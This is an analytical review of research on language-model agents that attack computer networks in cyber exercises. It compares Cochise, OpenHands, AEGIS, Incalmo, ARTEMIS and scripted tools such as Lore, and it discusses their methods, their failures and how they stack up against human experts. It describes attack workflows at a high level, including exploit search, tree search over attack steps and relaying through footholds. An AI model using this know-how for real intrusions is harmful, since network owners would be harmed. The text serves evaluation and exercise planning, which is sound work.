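Tung and colleagues banned password guessing and also named several tools that the agents must not use. One of these was the tool Cochise had used most in the original evaluation, with 244 calls across the six runs. It can list accounts and shared folders as well as try passwords, so the ban affected more than guessing. Password attacks had also been Cochise's most common technique, with 62 tasks, though this number includes cracking captured password data offline, without contacting the target.

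Organisers may have good reasons for such rules. Guessing passwords can lock people out of their accounts, and Tung and colleagues had declared password strength out of scope. The rules can't fully explain Cochise's failure, because OpenHands worked under the same rules and found a permitted way in every time.

But the two agents had different tools. Tung and colleagues list a web search tool among their changes to OpenHands, but not among those to Cochise. Searching the web may have helped OpenHands find a suitable exploit, so the difference in results may not come entirely from the scaffolds' designs.

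Another rule barred Cochise and OpenHands from using SSH, a common way of logging in to machines remotely. AEGIS uses SSH to try the passwords it finds. Neither Cochise nor OpenHands got far enough for this rule to explain its failure, but anyone comparing them with AEGIS on later steps of an attack path would have to give all three the same rules.

### Who or what failed

To decide what caused each failure, Tung and colleagues ask whether a skilled human tester with the same information would have succeeded. If so, they attribute the failure to a choice the agent could have made differently rather than to the environment. They take this rule from Bernard Weiner's 1985 theory of achievement motivation, which is about how people explain their own successes and failures.

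Using this rule, they identify three habits. Each is plausible, but each also has a direct test that the study doesn't report:

| Habit | What the agents did | A test of whether it mattered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assuming instead of testing | Cochise dismissed exploits because of version numbers | Run the dismissed exploits on the same server |
| Searching narrowly | Cochise stayed on one web server, and OpenHands searched one internal subnet | Tell the agent to survey every reachable machine first, then run it again |
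| Reacting late | OpenHands broke in again each time its connection dropped | Give it a stable connection and see whether it reaches another machine |

The case for the first habit is the weakest. Tung and colleagues describe one of the dismissed exploits as potentially working, but they also report that none of the weaknesses Cochise identified was exploitable on the target. If the dismissed exploit was for one of these, testing it would have confirmed that Cochise was right to reject it, and the only benefit would have been moving on sooner. The researchers had full access to the network and could have settled whether the exploit worked in less than an hour.

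There is better evidence that the agents searched too narrowly. OpenHands found a way in that Cochise missed, so Cochise could have found it with a broader search. OpenHands probably overlooked machines as well, because it scanned only one subnet and the network had four compartments.

The runs best support the claim that OpenHands reacted late, because the connection dropped eight times and OpenHands responded the same way each time. But it's not clear why the connections dropped. The range had faults serious enough to stop the runs, and the study doesn't rule out that these faults also broke some connections. If they did, the environment was partly responsible, even though a good tester would have prepared for dropped connections.

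All three diagnoses depend on what the researchers believe an expert would do. They acknowledge this, describing skilled testers' behaviour "in our experience", but no expert attempted the network under the agents' rules and time limits. Real experts may also be less disciplined than the researchers assume. Happe and Cito cite interviews in which professional penetration testers said they often fixate on one line of attack and ignore the alternatives, the same fault that Tung and colleagues find in Cochise.

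Hindsight may also have influenced the judgement. Someone who already knows a way through a network can easily pick out the moment when an agent turned away from it. According to Tung and colleagues, one of AEGIS's paths uses a flaw disclosed in March 2025, and AEGIS generated its paths about five months after that disclosure. The six runs used a version of Sonnet 4.5 dated 29 September 2025. If those dates are right, the researchers probably knew at least one working path before the runs.

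Even when the agent causes a failure, the fault may lie in its scaffold rather than its model. In one of Cochise's original runs, for example, the planner instructed the executor to crack a captured password hash (a scrambled form of a password) but didn't include the hash. The executor retained nothing from the previous task, so it had to search for the hash or capture it again. A scaffold that kept a shared record of findings would have prevented this without any change to the model.

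Results from Incalmo, the scaffold with hand-curated actions, suggest that such effects can be large. According to Campus Technology's *Research* (2025), models using Incalmo completed the full attack in five of ten test networks. These included small models such as Claude Haiku 3.5, while larger models without Incalmo failed entirely. An evaluator who had tested only the larger models without Incalmo would have blamed the models for a problem that better software could solve.

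A specialised scaffold can also make a model perform worse. Peng and colleagues gave their challenges to two ordinary coding agents with only simple prompts, and these agents beat most of the 13 specialised systems. Similarly, OpenHands did better than Cochise at CIDeX. Peng and colleagues then removed the external knowledge base from six systems and reran them. Three improved markedly, one from a score of 42 to 57, and the logs showed that the knowledge bases had led the agents to pursue the wrong weaknesses.

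Changing one part, leaving the rest alone and seeing whether the result changes is a much better way to find a cause than asking what an expert would have done. AEGIS later produced a working path on the same network, but it doesn't test the three habits this way. Besides a routine for stabilising connections, it has a different model, white-box access and a different search method, so its success doesn't show which change mattered.

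An easier check is possible when an agent narrowly fails. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2026), a report on how to repeat the original Cochise evaluation, describes a category of "Almost-There" attacks, which would have worked with a minimal change. In one, Cochise chose a suitable tool to crack a password but gave it the data in the wrong format. In another, it targeted the correct server but named the wrong domain. The experts who reviewed the logs could replay attacks on the practice network, so they didn't have to rely only on their judgement.

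The report covers five combinations of models with six runs each. It explains how to repeat the work but doesn't independently confirm it, because the same two researchers wrote it. They have published the logs of all the runs, so other experts can check whether they agree with the researchers' explanations of the failures. For the CIDeX runs, Tung and colleagues list their changes to the tools, but their released materials don't include the logs.

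### From practice networks to exercise networks

*On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security* (Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues, 2025) analysed benchmarks for offensive agents and found that they often test skills in isolated or simplified scenarios, without the connected chains of steps that real attacks involve. This is a general reason for caution, since an organiser who had read only the original Cochise results might have expected it to do well at CIDeX.

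Happe and Cito chose GOAD for its realism. Its servers depend on one another, its simulated users create traffic that an attacker can exploit, and too many wrong passwords lock an account. But GOAD is also forgiving, because an attacker who starts inside the network can reach all of its many weaknesses. An agent that wastes half an hour on one can still succeed with another. On a network divided into compartments, an agent that doesn't get through the outermost one has no chance to use its other skills.

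Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) make a similar point about criminals in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. Tests had shown that language models write convincing phishing emails, yet the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. Perhaps writing the emails was never what limited the attackers. If so, a test of email writing would measure a real skill but predict little about the number of attacks.

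Their subject is real-world crime, so the argument applies to exercises only by extension, but it fits the Cochise results well. The practice network measured how well Cochise could take over accounts from inside, while the obstacle at CIDeX was getting into the network.

Poor transfer can also make agents look worse than they are. Lukošiūtė and Swanda note that a benchmark's scaffold is only one of many an attacker could use, and that a determined attacker might build a better one. Exercise organisers might too. A failure by Cochise and OpenHands at CIDeX is a reason not to use those two tools unchanged on that network, but a team that spent a week adapting them might still succeed.

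The best evidence about an exercise network therefore comes from tests on that network, or on one with the same starting point, compartments and rules. Tung and colleagues took this approach, which is the main strength of their study. Tests on single hosts or flat networks would have missed OpenHands' problems with keeping its foothold and finding the next machine.

### After Claude Sonnet 4.5

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a fair choice of model in late 2025, and the two agents, a specialist and a strong generalist, were also reasonable choices. But two agents can't represent every tool that existed, and the trial didn't include Incalmo, for example. The conclusion about "existing tools" applied at best to that moment, and the tools have changed a great deal since.

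Cochise has improved. In spring 2026, its developers reported on the blog of netidee, an Austrian programme that funds internet projects, that a recent build with Google's Gemini 3 Flash reliably takes control of one or two of GOAD's three domains. The original evaluation counted individual compromised accounts. The new result is the developers' own, on the practice network they have always used, so it doesn't show that Cochise could now break in at CIDeX.

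Stronger models have also completed The Last Ones and Zero Energy, so it's no longer plausible that agents in general can't move through a network of several machines. These results are more relevant to OpenHands's problems than to Cochise's, because Cochise had to break in from outside and the models on these two ranges did not. None of the results comes from the CIDeX network, where a new run could still fail for reasons unrelated to the model.

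Repeating the test would now cost little in model fees. An attack on GOAD with the newer Cochise build costs less than two euros, so the 29 runs needed to show that an agent almost never succeeds would cost under 60 euros, though a larger network would probably cost more. Resetting the range is likely to be the greater burden. Happe and Cito recommend rebuilding the practice network after every run because the attacks damage it, and a full installation takes two to three hours for only five servers. Organisers who can restore all their machines from saved copies overnight could finish the 29 runs in about a month.

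## What a successful attack path shows

AEGIS found a working path to the domain controller on the same network where Cochise and OpenHands never got past one machine. That shows such a system can succeed there, but it's hard to say how much the language model contributed, because AEGIS had full access to the network, fixed software did part of the work, and people helped at several points.

### Three stages of preparation

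AEGIS works in four stages, and the first three prepare for the attack. Every step that requires a language model uses Kimi K2 0905, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

AEGIS begins by scanning the network from the inside. The organisers give it a list of the machines and a login that works on all of them. Scripts record the software, services and open ports on each machine, then scan from every machine to every other to find out which connections the firewalls allow. The model's only role at this stage is to choose extra scans for particular applications. AEGIS therefore doesn't have to discover the network as an outside attacker would. At CIDeX, this stage also found open ports, default passwords and loose firewall rules that the organisers hadn't intended.

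In the second stage, AEGIS looks for published exploits. For each program and version, it searches the web for known vulnerabilities, then searches GitHub and the Exploit Database for code that exploits them. The model scores each GitHub project from 1 to 4 for simplicity and from 1 to 4 for documentation, and the projects with the highest product of the two scores are tested first. A very simple but badly explained exploit (4 × 1 = 4) is therefore tested after one that is fairly good on both counts (3 × 3 = 9). The model also suggests up to five misconfigurations to exploit on each machine and, for staff desktops, up to five ways to deceive the user. An outside attacker can search the same websites, but often has to guess which version a machine is running.

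AEGIS then tests each exploit separately, from a machine in the same compartment as the target, and uses the file check to confirm success. An outside attacker would have to reach a machine before learning that an exploit doesn't work there. The model records each exploit that passes as a possible step, with a confidence score and instructions for repeating it.

Only the fourth stage resembles a real attack. AEGIS starts from a machine outside the network and has to gain every foothold by executing a step. But it already has a map and a list of exploits that have worked on these machines, so it only has to find an order in which the exploits connect. It also gets help from fixed routines for stabilising connections and trying passwords. If a target is out of reach, AEGIS relays its traffic through machines it already controls, and the model rewrites the instructions to match. To reach the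 domain controller, it had to relay traffic through the web server in the outermost compartment.

### Searching by executing

AEGIS has to be selective about which actions it tries, because each action in the fourth stage takes 10 to 20 minutes. If ten actions were possible at every point, trying every sequence of up to four would take 11,110 actions, or about 77 days at ten minutes each.

It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. The tree starts from the attacker's initial state, each branch is a step, and each branch leads to a new set of footholds. AEGIS picks a promising step, executes it, updates the values of the steps that led there, and lists what is possible next. A game-playing program can learn which moves are good from thousands of simulated games. AEGIS can't afford that, so it calculates starting values before the search begins:

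Q = p × 0.9 × V

Here Q is the value of a step, p is its confidence score, and V is the value of the state the step leads to. V is the highest Q among the steps available from that state. The 0.9 discount makes longer paths worth less.

Suppose a path has two steps and reaching the goal is worth 1. If the last step has a confidence score of 0.9, its value is 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. If the first step has a score of 0.8, its value is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.58. A direct step to the goal would need a score of about 0.65 to match that value. AEGIS would therefore start with the two-step path if the direct step scored 0.6, and with the direct step if it scored 0.7.

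If a step fails, AEGIS sets its value to zero and doesn't try it again from the same set of footholds. This saves time, but Tung and colleagues acknowledge that the same exploit can fail on one attempt and succeed on another. If the scores in the example were true success rates and the steps were independent, the path would work 72% of the time. AEGIS would abandon the path in the other 28% of searches, unless it retried the failed step from a different set of footholds.

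When AEGIS chooses its next step, it adds a bonus for steps it has tried less often, but gives that bonus little weight because each experiment is slow. The starting values account for at most four steps ahead, and the search typically ends after two to four actions, so executing one path takes 20 to 80 minutes. The mathematical guarantees of tree search depend on many repetitions, so they hardly apply with so few trials. The result depends mostly on the confidence scores and the tests behind them. Tung and colleagues don't compare the tree search with a simpler rule, such as always trying the step with the highest starting value, so it's unclear how much the tree search helps.

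### Three paths out of several

AEGIS generated several paths on the CIDeX network, and the organisers chose three. They combined the two shorter paths into one scenario and used the longer one, which leads to the domain controller, for another. Tung and colleagues don't say that the shorter paths reached the domain controller.

Tung and colleagues don't report how many searches AEGIS ran, how many found nothing, or the number of paths they describe as "several". Their results would fit three usable paths from four searches, which would make AEGIS dependable, but also three from sixty, which would mean that using it takes a lot of patience and reviewing.

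The way searches ended makes it harder to work out a success rate. A search stops when AEGIS reaches the goal, when no branch has any value left or, commonly, when an operator sees a path they like. Searches that operators stopped for this reason have a 100% success rate by construction. To measure a real rate, testers would have to fix the goal and time limit in advance and count the searches that found nothing.

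### What people did

Each kind of human help narrows what the result shows about AEGIS:

| What people did | What the result still shows | What it doesn't show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set the goal and wrote instructions for what to do there | AEGIS can find a route to a target that someone names | It can choose a target worth attacking |
| Played the deceived user | AEGIS can make an attachment and use the foothold it gives | A real employee would open it |
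| Guided the evasion of security software | AEGIS can make evasive files with some help | It can make them from general prompts |
| Stopped the search | The search reached a path that an operator liked | AEGIS can recognise a good path |
| Chose three paths for the exercise | Some of AEGIS's paths were good enough to use | Its typical path is good enough |

After AEGIS finishes, Tung and colleagues also leave it to human experts to make the attack fit a particular kind of attacker, add techniques that AEGIS doesn't generate, and prepare the scenario for use.

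This help isn't a problem for an organiser, who would set the goal and choose among the candidates anyway. But an organiser needs to know how much staff time each kind of help takes, and the study doesn't break that down. The help matters more when Tung and colleagues present AEGIS as evidence of what offensive AI can do, for use in AI safety policy. A criminal wouldn't have a login to every machine, which they count as a safeguard against misuse. The result is evidence of what a model can do for people who already control the network, but much weaker evidence of what an agent could do alone.

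### Did white-box access make the difference?

Tung and colleagues conclude from the contrast with Cochise and OpenHands that white-box information "currently provides a substantial advantage". That's plausible, but the two trials differed in much more than access:

| | Cochise and OpenHands | AEGIS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Black-box | White-box |
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2 0905 |
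| Scaffold | Discovers the network as it attacks | Four stages, tree search and fixed routines |
| Passwords | No guessing and no SSH logins | Tries found passwords, including over SSH |
| End of a run | Infrastructure fault after 2 to 5.5 hours | Goal reached, no options left, or operator satisfied |
| Attempts | Three per agent | Not reported |

AEGIS's success would be more impressive if Kimi K2 was the weaker attacker of the two models. But nobody ran both models in the same scaffold, so we can only guess whether it was.

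The scaffold is a more serious rival explanation. In AEGIS, separate calls to the model track every terminal, check that a command has finished, maintain a checklist, condense earlier reasoning and offer a second opinion after repeated failures. An agent could have all of this support without white-box access.

OpenHands exploited one of the same web-server flaws as AEGIS, and did so from outside, so finding that way in didn't require white-box access. The two systems diverged afterwards, when OpenHands kept losing its connection. AEGIS had a routine for stabilising connections, which doesn't require white-box access. It also had a map of the inner compartments and exploits already tested there, both of which require that access.

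A trial with four conditions could separate access from staging:

| | One continuous workflow | Separate stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | The agent starts outside and plans its own work | The agent scans, searches, tests and attacks what it can reach, then repeats this from each new foothold |
| White-box | The agent gets the map, software lists and logins to every machine, and plans its own work | AEGIS |

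All four would use the same model, tools, rules and time limit, and no operator could stop a run early. The white-box agents would lose their logins before a final attack, which would start from outside on a reset network. The black-box staged version can't copy AEGIS exactly, because black-box access rules out testing an exploit on a machine the agent hasn't reached.

The existing comparison covers only two diagonally opposite cells of this table. Suppose the full trial gave black-box success rates of 10% with a continuous workflow and 20% with a staged one, and white-box rates of 30% and 80%. White-box access would add 20 percentage points to the continuous workflow and 60 to the staged one, so access and staging together would raise the success rate by much more than the sum of their separate effects. If the black-box staged agent instead reached 70%, most of AEGIS's advantage would come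 from staging, and the conclusion about white-box information would be largely wrong.

Twenty runs per condition would be enough to detect the larger of these differences but not the smaller ones. If access made no difference to a continuous workflow, a gap at least as wide as 2 successes against 6 would still appear about 24% of the time by Fisher's exact test. The trial would take 80 runs. An exercise with six blue teams has six copies of the network, so the organisers could finish in two weeks at one run per copy per day.

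### Telling agents what the vulnerability is

The closest existing experiment on information alone is by Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*. They gave five open-source attacking agents, all using Gemini 3 Pro, the same 50 vulnerable web systems. Each agent first had to identify the vulnerability. If it failed, the researchers told it the answer and let it try the exploit anyway. They ran everything twice, with and without a library of exploit templates:

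| | Identified the vulnerability | Exploited it, told the answer if necessary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the library | 48–58% | 48–66% |
| With the library | 84–90% | 62–90% |

Yu and colleagues emphasise the gap between 90% success at exploitation and about 50% at reconnaissance, but the 90% is the best result with the library, and the 50% comes from runs without it. The gap mostly disappears when both figures come from runs under the same conditions. With the library, four of the five agents did worse at exploitation than at identification.

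In 51 cases without the library, an agent missed the vulnerability but exploited it after learning what it was. If these all come from the 250 trials behind the table's first row, as the context suggests, the agents missed 116 vulnerabilities and exploited 44% of them once told what they were. The right information therefore helps a lot, though it wasn't enough in the other 56% of cases. A test that never provides it will understate an agent's skill at exploitation.

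Peng and colleagues found something similar on a challenge built around a known vulnerability. In about 57% of attempts, the agent linked the target to the right entry in the public catalogue but couldn't produce a working exploit. They also found that stored knowledge helped reliably only when it contained validated exploits for specific vulnerabilities. AEGIS's third stage produces such exploits, which suggests that white-box access may help most by letting AEGIS test them in advance. This is an inference, because both studies used web targets and neither tested paths across a network of several machines.

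### Incalmo and its library of actions

Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) provide evidence on the black-box case in *Incalmo*. Their benchmark, MHBench, has 40 networks of 22 to 50 hosts. The attacker has to steal data in ten of them and gain full control of key machines in the other 30. Incalmo starts outside the network with a goal and a range of addresses, so it has to discover the network.

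The language model in Incalmo chooses among five kinds of task: scan, move to another machine, raise an account's privileges, look for information, and take data out. Ordinary software then carries out the task using a library of known exploits, so the model doesn't write attack commands itself. Other services record what the attack has discovered, compute possible routes and maintain the footholds.

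One network is modelled on the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. Incalmo first took over a web server that gave it no further access. It then took over a second one, found stored passwords there, and used them to reach the databases. It copied data from all 48 of them within 54 minutes.

Singer and colleagues compared Incalmo with a simpler agent that wrote its own commands. Both used Claude Sonnet 4 and had five attempts per network, with a limit of 75 minutes each:

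| | Incalmo | Agent writing its own commands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Networks with at least one target taken in at least one attempt | 37 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Networks with at least one target taken in all five attempts | 28 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Networks with every target taken across the five attempts | 9 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

A network counts towards the headline figure of 37 out of 40 if any one of five attempts took any one target. Unlike the AEGIS study, this one reports enough to put bounds on the success rate per attempt. Incalmo must have succeeded in between 149 and 176 of its 200 attempts, or about 75% to 88%. The simpler agent succeeded in at most 12, or 6%.

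Since the model and the access were the same, structure alone can make an enormous difference without white-box information. That weakens the case for crediting AEGIS's success to access. But Incalmo's structure includes exploits that its developers had selected and made to work beforehand. They also built the benchmark, so the exploit library was likely to contain what was needed to attack its networks. In both systems, much of the technical work is done before the model starts, because AEGIS has already tested exploits on the target network and Incalmo's developers have supplied working ones.

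Singer and colleagues measured how much of the work Incalmo's own software does. When they replaced its five kinds of task with 19 smaller predefined actions, such as reading a file, Incalmo failed on all ten networks they tried, with each of ten models. In another test, they had Claude Sonnet 3.5 carry out the tasks as well as plan them, and it failed on all three networks. It succeeded on all three when it carried out only the movement between machines and Incalmo's software did the rest. These results support only the claim that a language model can plan an attack across many machines when reliable software executes it. The models are old, and Sonnet had only ten interactions per task, so the failures don't show that a current model would need the same help.

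Unlike Incalmo, AEGIS assembled its own set of exploits from public sources. This would be useful to an organiser whose network runs unusual software, because nobody has to add each exploit by hand.

White-box access might still help on networks like the three that Incalmo didn't solve. These required scans from both inside and outside the network, and the model didn't seem to understand that a scan's results depend on where it starts. AEGIS avoids this problem by scanning from every machine before the attack begins.

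### Exploits the model may have seen before

Tung and colleagues say they can't tell whether AEGIS's performance reflects general ability or memorised training data. Most of the known flaws in AEGIS's paths have catalogue numbers from 2022 and 2023, so Kimi K2's training data may well have included exploits for them. It's much less likely to have included a whole path, because that depends on the layout of a private exercise network. Memorisation could therefore explain success at individual steps better than success at linking them together.

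Their partial reply is that one path uses a flaw from March 2025, which could be evidence of ability beyond the training data. The flaw is in Windows File Explorer and can expose a scrambled form of a user's password. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, gives the flaw's publication date as 11 March.

It is unclear whether the disclosure came after the model's training data ends. OpenRouter, which provides access to many companies' models, lists a release date of 4 September 2025 for Kimi K2 0905 and a knowledge cut-off of December 2024. Atlas Cloud's *Kimi K2 Instruct 0905* gives a cut-off of April 2025, which would put the disclosure inside the training period. According to Microsoft Azure's *Kimi K2 Instruct*, the provider hasn't supplied a cut-off date.

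Even with the earlier cut-off, AEGIS could have looked up the exploit, because it searches the web. In *Windows File Explorer Spoofing Vulnerability (CVE-2025-24071)* (2025), the security company NSFOCUS reported on 19 March that details of the flaw and a demonstration exploit were already public, months before AEGIS generated its paths. If the model hadn't seen the flaw in training, the example shows that AEGIS can find a recent exploit and get it to work on a particular machine, but it isn't evidence that the model could devise one.

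Looking up exploits is good enough for an exercise. AEGIS is meant to use published exploits, so it doesn't matter to an organiser if the model also remembers some of them. Memorisation is a problem when someone uses the result to predict performance on software with no published exploits, or to compare models that may have seen different amounts of the test during training.

Singer and colleagues face a milder version of the problem. They reason that models may not have seen challenges like MHBench, since earlier systems failed on it. This is weak evidence, because an agent can have seen a solution and still fail to carry it out. The comparison between their two agents is more convincing, because both used the same model and any memory of the networks should have helped the simpler agent too. Later models may train on MHBench now that it is public, so they propose keeping some networks private.

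To find out how much AEGIS depends on published exploits, a tester could plant weaknesses that nobody has written about, then run AEGIS with and without web search. Yu and colleagues suggest a version in which the tester tells the agent where the weakness is and its general type, but not its catalogue number, so that the agent has to work out the exploit instead of finding one.

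## Comparing agents with human experts and scripted tools

AEGIS can produce a working attack path, but organisers already have other ways to get one. They can ask a red team to write it, or run a scripted tool that picks its steps from a library of attacks. Whether AEGIS is worth using depends on how it compares with these alternatives, and each possible baseline answers a different question:

| Baseline | Question it answers |
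| --- | --- |
| An expert with the same access and time | Is the agent as good at this task as a person? |
| The red team's finished scenario | Can the agent's path replace the one organisers would otherwise use? |
| A scripted attack tool | Does a language model add anything to fixed rules and ready-made attacks? |
| A planner on an attack graph | Does carrying out the attack find paths that calculation would miss? |
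| A general coding agent | Does the specialised scaffold help? |
| An expert assisted by the agent | Does the agent save experts time or improve their work? |

Tung and colleagues compared AEGIS's paths with the red team's finished scenarios. This comparison is useful to an organiser who wants to know whether AEGIS's paths could replace those scenarios. It doesn't show whether AEGIS plans as well as an expert, because the red team had far more time and no expert tried the task in the time AEGIS took.

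A planner would take little work to add as a baseline, since AEGIS already builds an attack graph from the exploits that pass its tests. A short script could try those exploits in a fixed order on every machine it can reach until it gets to the goal. If the script also reached the domain controller, linking the exploits would be the easy part, and the language model's main contribution would be finding and testing them.

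An expert assisted by AEGIS is closest to how Tung and colleagues expect organisers to use the system, which they call a force multiplier for human red teams. Organisers could test this claim by giving AEGIS to some red teamers and not others, then comparing the staff hours each group needs to produce an acceptable scenario. The CIDeX study didn't include such a trial.

### Person-months and days

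Tung and colleagues report that the two human-written scenarios took up to 30 person-months of expert effort, and that AEGIS cuts scenario development "from months to days". They don't break down the days, so the two figures may not be comparable. Person-months measure labour, while "days" could mean staff time or the time the software runs. A ten-day AEGIS run would take little more than one day of labour if one person checked it for an hour a day, but 50 person-days, or about two and a half person-months, if five people worked with it full time.

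Thirty person-months is a plausible figure for a large exercise. Holm and Helgeson say that Locked Shields can involve a hundred red team members, each spending weeks preparing and running the attacks. At three weeks each, that would be almost 70 person-months, although that total includes the live attacks as well as the planning.

A fair comparison would count the same kinds of work on both sides:

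| Work | Human red team | AEGIS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building the tools | Attack tools and scripts the team has made for itself | Developing and maintaining AEGIS |
| Finding a path | Research and testing, including ideas that fail | Setting up and watching searches, including those that fail |
| Choosing | Discussing which ideas to keep | Experts' review of the candidate paths |
| Completing the scenario | Persistence, cover story and fit to a particular attacker | The same work, which AEGIS leaves to people |
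| Rehearsal | Running the scenario before the exercise | The same |

The labour spent building AEGIS matters less the more often organisers use it. Suppose AEGIS took B person-months to build, each AEGIS scenario takes c person-months of staff time, and each human-written one takes h. AEGIS starts to save labour after B / (h − c) scenarios. The CIDeX figure gives an h of up to 15. If h were 15 and B were 60, AEGIS would start to save labour after five scenarios with a c of 3, or after 12 with a c of 10.

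The value of h is also doubtful, because the human scenarios were larger than AEGIS's. If a red team could write a scenario as small as AEGIS's in five person-months, the break-even point with the original B and c would be 30 scenarios. B and c are invented here, but the saving does depend on numbers the study doesn't give. Organisers could collect most of those numbers by keeping timesheets.

### Four hosts against twenty-eight

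Tung and colleagues used the runbooks to compare the structure of the four scenarios. Scenario A combines two of AEGIS's shorter paths, and scenario B is the longer path to the domain controller:

| | AEGIS A | AEGIS B | Human, state-style attacker | Human, criminal group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hosts compromised | 3 | 4 | 11 | 28 |
| Attack phases covered, of 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Exploits for catalogued flaws | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
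| Other techniques | 4 | 5 | 14 | 10 |
| Ways of obtaining credentials | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Most moves from the first foothold | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The human scenarios involve many more hosts, mostly because of mass distribution. Once the attackers controlled the Windows domain, they used its own management features and scripted logins to take over many machines at once. AEGIS instead moves from one machine to the next.

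The criminal scenario had the most compromised hosts but the shortest chain, with only one move from the first foothold. Its total of 28 hosts therefore reflects the size of the network more than the difficulty of the attack. If the organisers had installed 300 identical desktops instead of 30, the same distribution step might have compromised nearly all of them without any new idea from the red team. In AEGIS's scenario B, by contrast, the attack took four hosts in three moves, so every compromised host was a link in the chain.

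A better measure of the planning would count the hosts an attacker compromises before controlling the domain, and treat mass distribution as one further step. The total still matters to the blue team, because defenders with 28 compromised machines have to decide which to disconnect first and how to restore them all, while defenders with four can deal with them one by one. But a higher total doesn't always make a better exercise. In the exercises that Holm and Helgeson help run, the attack typically targets only some of the machines, to focus the analysts' attention.

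The difference in techniques is harder to dismiss. AEGIS misses one phase, installation, in which an attacker sets up ways to keep its access. Each human scenario had two to four installation techniques. Even if all of these count among the "other techniques" and are excluded, at least ten remain in the state-style scenario and six in the criminal one, compared with AEGIS's four and five. The phase count doesn't show this gap because one technique is enough to cover a phase.

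AEGIS also relies more on catalogued flaws, since it searches for published exploits. The criminal scenario used none and instead abused the way Active Directory normally handles logins, copies account data and distributes settings. The difference affects how well a path survives an exercise. A blue team can patch a catalogued flaw, but it usually can't patch a normal Windows feature and has to change settings or watch for misuse instead.

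The human scenarios were more varied and more complete, but the difference was smaller than the host counts, 28 against four, suggest. The comparison covers only four scenarios from one exercise, and the organisers had picked the AEGIS scenarios from a larger set. The blue teams rated the two kinds of scenario about equally, so the extra techniques may matter less for training than for realism.

### Ten professionals on a university network

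A tester has to give an agent and experts the same task to compare them directly. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) did this in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, using a university's live computer science network of about 8,000 hosts. Ten professionals and several agents looked for vulnerabilities from the same kind of attacking machine. The comparison covered about ten hours of work.

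The researchers built their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model creates other agents for particular tasks and a separate module checks their findings. They ran it once with GPT-5 and once with a mixture of models. They scored each valid finding for its technical difficulty and its severity:

| Participant | Valid findings | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best professional | 13 | 111.4 |
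| ARTEMIS, mixture of models | 9 | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), GPT-5 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent (a simpler security agent), GPT-5 | 4 | 19.4 |

ARTEMIS with the mixture of models came second overall. Its rank doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, because it also came second on severity alone and third on difficulty alone. However, two of its 11 reports were false. The formula doesn't penalise false reports, but an organiser would have to spend time checking them.

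Lin and colleagues say that certain ARTEMIS variants cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The $18 variant used only GPT-5 and came seventh, while the variant that came second cost $59 an hour. The $60 figure is based on the average salary of a US penetration tester, but the study paid its participants much more, a flat $2,000 each for at least ten hours' work. The agents' costs don't include the researcher who watched them throughout.

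The ten professionals' scores ranged from 25.4 to 111.4, so a study with only one of them could have made the better ARTEMIS configuration look almost four times as good as a human, or clearly worse, depending on who was chosen. The professionals also differed in what they found, and most of the 49 distinct vulnerabilities were each found by only one or two people.

The scaffold made a large difference. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS scored 53.2, Codex 38.6 and CyAgent 19.4. Peng and colleagues found that ordinary coding agents beat most specialised systems on their challenges, so specialisation helps only in some cases. This is a good reason to include a general agent as a baseline in each evaluation.

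These scores are for separate vulnerabilities, not attack paths, and ARTEMIS might do worse on paths. After finding a vulnerability, the best professionals were more likely to use it to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to report it and move on. The scoring may have encouraged this by rewarding findings. The models date from 2025 and each agent ran only once, so the ranking is a poor guide to what agents can do now. The method would still work for exercises if the task were to produce a complete path.

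### Lore and other scripted attackers

Scripted attack tools don't need a language model to choose actions or write commands. The most successful in published tests is Lore, from the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI). Hannes Holm first described it in a journal article published online in 2022 and in print in 2023. It can now carry out about 6,000 techniques, most of them from well-known open-source tools. Rules determine which actions are possible at each moment, and a trained model ranks them. Tung and colleagues describe Lore as using reinforcement learning, but Holm and Helgeson, who work at FOI, say its current models learned from labelled examples.

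Holm and Helgeson tested Lore against three other tools on a range with 56 machines. Each test began with a foothold on one machine, which left 55 to take:

| Tool | Machines found, on average | Machines compromised, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lore | 56 | 53 |
| CALDERA | 15 | 4 |
| Infection Monkey | 13 | 0 |
| Deep Exploit | 0 | 0 |

Lore took about three hours and had to cross two internal boundaries to reach the industrial control machines. It did almost equally well whether it started with an ordinary account or an administrator's. This is a high standard for a language-model agent to match, though the conditions were favourable. The machines had no antivirus software, all of them accepted remote logins, and Lore could guess passwords. Lore's developers ran the test on a network similar to ones it had encountered before, and they acknowledge that this biased the results in its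 favour.

The other tools failed because their actions didn't fit the network. CALDERA took over machines only when it started with an account that had administrator rights on every Windows workstation. It had one way of moving between machines and didn't support the kinds of login with stolen passwords that it needed to get further. Deep Exploit tried about 2,000 exploits without success and never selected any of those that would have worked. Holm and Helgeson conclude that the rules mattered far more than the machine learning, because the rules made the necessary actions available.

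Incalmo, whose actions are also hand-built, had the same problem outside its developers' benchmark. Lin and colleagues report that it stalled during reconnaissance on the university network and found nothing. They attribute this to its rigid task structure.

A scripted tool is a demanding baseline when its actions fit the network, because it doesn't misread output or invent passwords, and its developers have already made each action work. An agent that beats Lore on a network of Windows machines with weak passwords is therefore impressive. It is much less impressive for an agent to beat Deep Exploit on a network where that tool has no suitable exploit.

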